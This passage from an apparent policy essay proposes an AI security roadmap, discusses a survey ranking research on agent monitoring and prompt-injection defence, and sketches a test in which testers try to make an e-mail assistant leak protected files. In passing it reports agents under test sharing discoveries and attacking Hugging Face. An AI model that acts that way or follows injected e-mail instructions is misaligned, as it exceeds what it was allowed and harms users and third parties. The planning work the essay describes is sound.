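Outsiders found the flaws in Rainbow and SIKE because NIST had published both designs. AI companies are unlikely to publish their best models, but they can let independent researchers test products, preferably before release. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) suggests that governments offer tax incentives for such testing and encourage companies to waive fees for researchers who cannot afford access.

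Someone then has to interpret the results for both fields. The chip planners alternated between separate and joint sessions because the lithography group's plans affected the groups working on wiring and materials. In AI, a joint session will achieve little if the machine-learning engineers think in averages, the security engineers think in worst cases, and nobody can explain each group's reasoning to the other. O'Brien and colleagues recommend scholarships and other training. These should start early because people take years to gain experience.

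Funding has to cover the work as well as the meetings. OMB tells agencies to fit new cryptography into upgrades they have already planned, which saves money. A firm could also tighten its AI assistant's permissions when it next rewrites the software. But a public test bed isn't part of any organization's planned upgrades, so it needs its own budget.

Finally, the people in charge have to revise the plan on a schedule and after serious incidents. Once OpenAI's agents were found trading discoveries, anyone who had assumed that agents under test would work separately should have dropped that assumption. Revision is easier if engineers have prepared for it. OMB asks for "cryptographic agility", meaning that an administrator can change the encryption method in a settings file without rewriting the program. An assistant is similarly easy to update if ordinary software outside the model enforces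 its permissions, because the firm can then change the model without changing the rules.

### What should come first?

O'Brien and colleagues ran their survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They invited 515 researchers and got answers from 53 between December 2024 and March 2025. The respondents chose categories that matched their expertise and rated research areas within them, from a list of 105, on two scales from 1 to 5. Importance meant that solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied the two averages:

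$$\text{promise} = \text{importance} \times \text{tractability}$$

It left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76. These are some of the results:

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Ratings on each scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
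| 8 | Security where several agents interact | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6–7 |
| 14 | Methods and measures for evaluating AI | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14–15 |
| 31 | Protecting a model's weights and the keys to them | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 4 |
| 41 | Securing the supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 6–7 |
| 44 | Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| 51 | Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 4 |

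Tests for dangerous abilities generally scored well. Several kinds of security engineering scored high for importance but low for tractability, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes of two to five years for them.

The exact ranks mean very little. Defending against prompt injection came 51st, but if one of the four people who rated its tractability had given a score two points higher, the average would have been 3.75 and the area would have tied for 35th. Different people also rated different areas, so some areas may rank higher because their specialists are more optimistic. Respondents were mostly rating their own fields, so it is unsurprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable.

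The survey is also a poor guide to what security specialists think. Of those who answered the question about expertise, 84% chose machine learning, AI, computer science or engineering, and security was not a separate option. A firm that sells e-mail assistants should not conclude from the survey that prompt injection can wait, because its definition of importance refers to losses of $10 billion, which stolen invoices would rarely cause.

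The results for monitoring and evaluation are firmer because more people rated these two areas, and their ratings varied less than those for almost any other area. Better measures are also a sensible place to start because nobody can check whether the other goals have been met without them. The more recent ranking by Gekker's group supports this too, with specifications for red teaming second for cost-effectiveness.

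But a promise score favours work that produces results within two years, and a roadmap also has to identify work that must begin now because it takes so long. In 1987, the chip planners realised that new lithography machines took years to develop and that they had to decide on them quickly. Securing the AI supply chain and protecting model weights probably also take long enough that they must begin now. A roadmap could therefore start with measurement and monitoring while also funding this slower engineering.

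### One item written out

The following item is an illustration. No organisation has agreed to it, and the numbers are invented.

| Part | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Goal | An outsider's e-mail cannot make an e-mail assistant send a protected file to an unapproved address. |
| Threat model | A fraudster can send the user any number of e-mails and attachments, and knows how the defences work. He has no password and no accomplice inside the firm. |
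| Measure | Sixty skilled testers work separately for 40 hours each, using any software they like, and none of them obtains a protected file. The assistant completes at least 80% as many ordinary tasks as it would without defences, and asks for approval no more than once per task on average. |
| Owner | A named official at a national AI testing institute is in charge of the item and runs the test. Each seller names an executive who answers for its product, and each model supplier names someone who must announce changes to the model. |
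| Dependencies | A shared test environment with realistic mailboxes, a reliable way to identify versions of models and products, and legal permission for the testers. |
| Dates | The institute publishes the test by 30 June 2027 and the first results by 31 December 2027. From 1 January 2029, public bodies buy only assistants that have passed. |
| Failure | A tester obtains a protected file, the assistant misses either target for usefulness, or the institute misses a date. The test itself fails if most testers cannot rob an assistant with no defences, or if a real fraudster who fits the threat model robs one that passed. |

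The number of testers comes from a simple calculation. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that all 60 would fail is

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$$

If none of the testers succeeds, we can reasonably believe that fewer than 5% of similar attackers would succeed with the same effort. With only 20 testers, the same result would be compatible with a success rate of nearly 14%. The calculation covers only attackers who work alone for a week, but real fraudsters share methods and may have months.

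The usefulness targets are demanding. Judging by their published tests, FIDES would have missed the first and SPIDES the second. The item also doesn't cover false summaries, which need a separate item.

### Is a roadmap worth the trouble?

AI may simply change too fast. Spencer and Seidel concede of roadmaps in general that "as soon as they are written, they are out of date". The chip planners expected complexity to grow fourfold every three years, or about 2.5 times between revisions two years apart. If the cyber tasks that AI models can complete unaided keep doubling in length every 4.7 months, they will grow over the same two years by a factor of

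$$2^{24/4.7} \approx 34$$

These are different quantities, but an AI roadmap with the same timetable would clearly have more catching up to do. The best remedy is to write goals that state what an attacker must not be able to obtain, without naming a technique. "No stranger can extract an invoice" will still make sense after three new generations of models. Test results will go out of date because testers with better AI will find more weaknesses, so the institute should repeat the test at least once a year and whenever a supplier makes a major change.

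Companies may also refuse to commit unless a law or the threat of lawsuits forces them to. The history of post-quantum cryptography mostly supports this objection. NIST's standards existed for almost two years before the president set binding deadlines, and those deadlines apply to federal agencies, with an exception for national security systems. Governments can influence private companies through what they buy, as the illustrative item would. But nobody buys a company's internal tests, so purchasing rules would not have made OpenAI isolate its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. A roadmap can define reasonable care for lawmakers and courts to use in such cases, but they would have to supply the penalties.

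Even applying known security methods takes a plan. OMB is trying to get agencies to apply them, and that effort needs deadlines, inventories and named officials. Existing methods also have gaps, since ordinary access controls can't catch a false summary. Many security practitioners would say that companies need to apply the methods they already have and that another plan is a distraction. They are right about much of what went wrong in 2026.

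A better-founded worry is that a single plan would suit large companies best. They can afford to send people to the meetings, and they may write their own methods into the requirements. Testing is also expensive. If sixty people each spent 40 hours testing a product at €100 an hour, it would cost €240,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it might ruin a start-up. The institute could instead test a few reference designs at public expense and let small firms show, with a much cheaper check, that they have followed one.

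A roadmap can exclude technical approaches as well as companies. The 1992 chip roadmap covered only mainstream silicon technology. An AI roadmap that assumed today's language models with controls around them might similarly neglect research on models that can separate instructions from data. NIST guarded against this problem by standardising cryptographic methods based on different mathematics and continuing to evaluate others. AI planners could reserve some funding for approaches outside the main plan.
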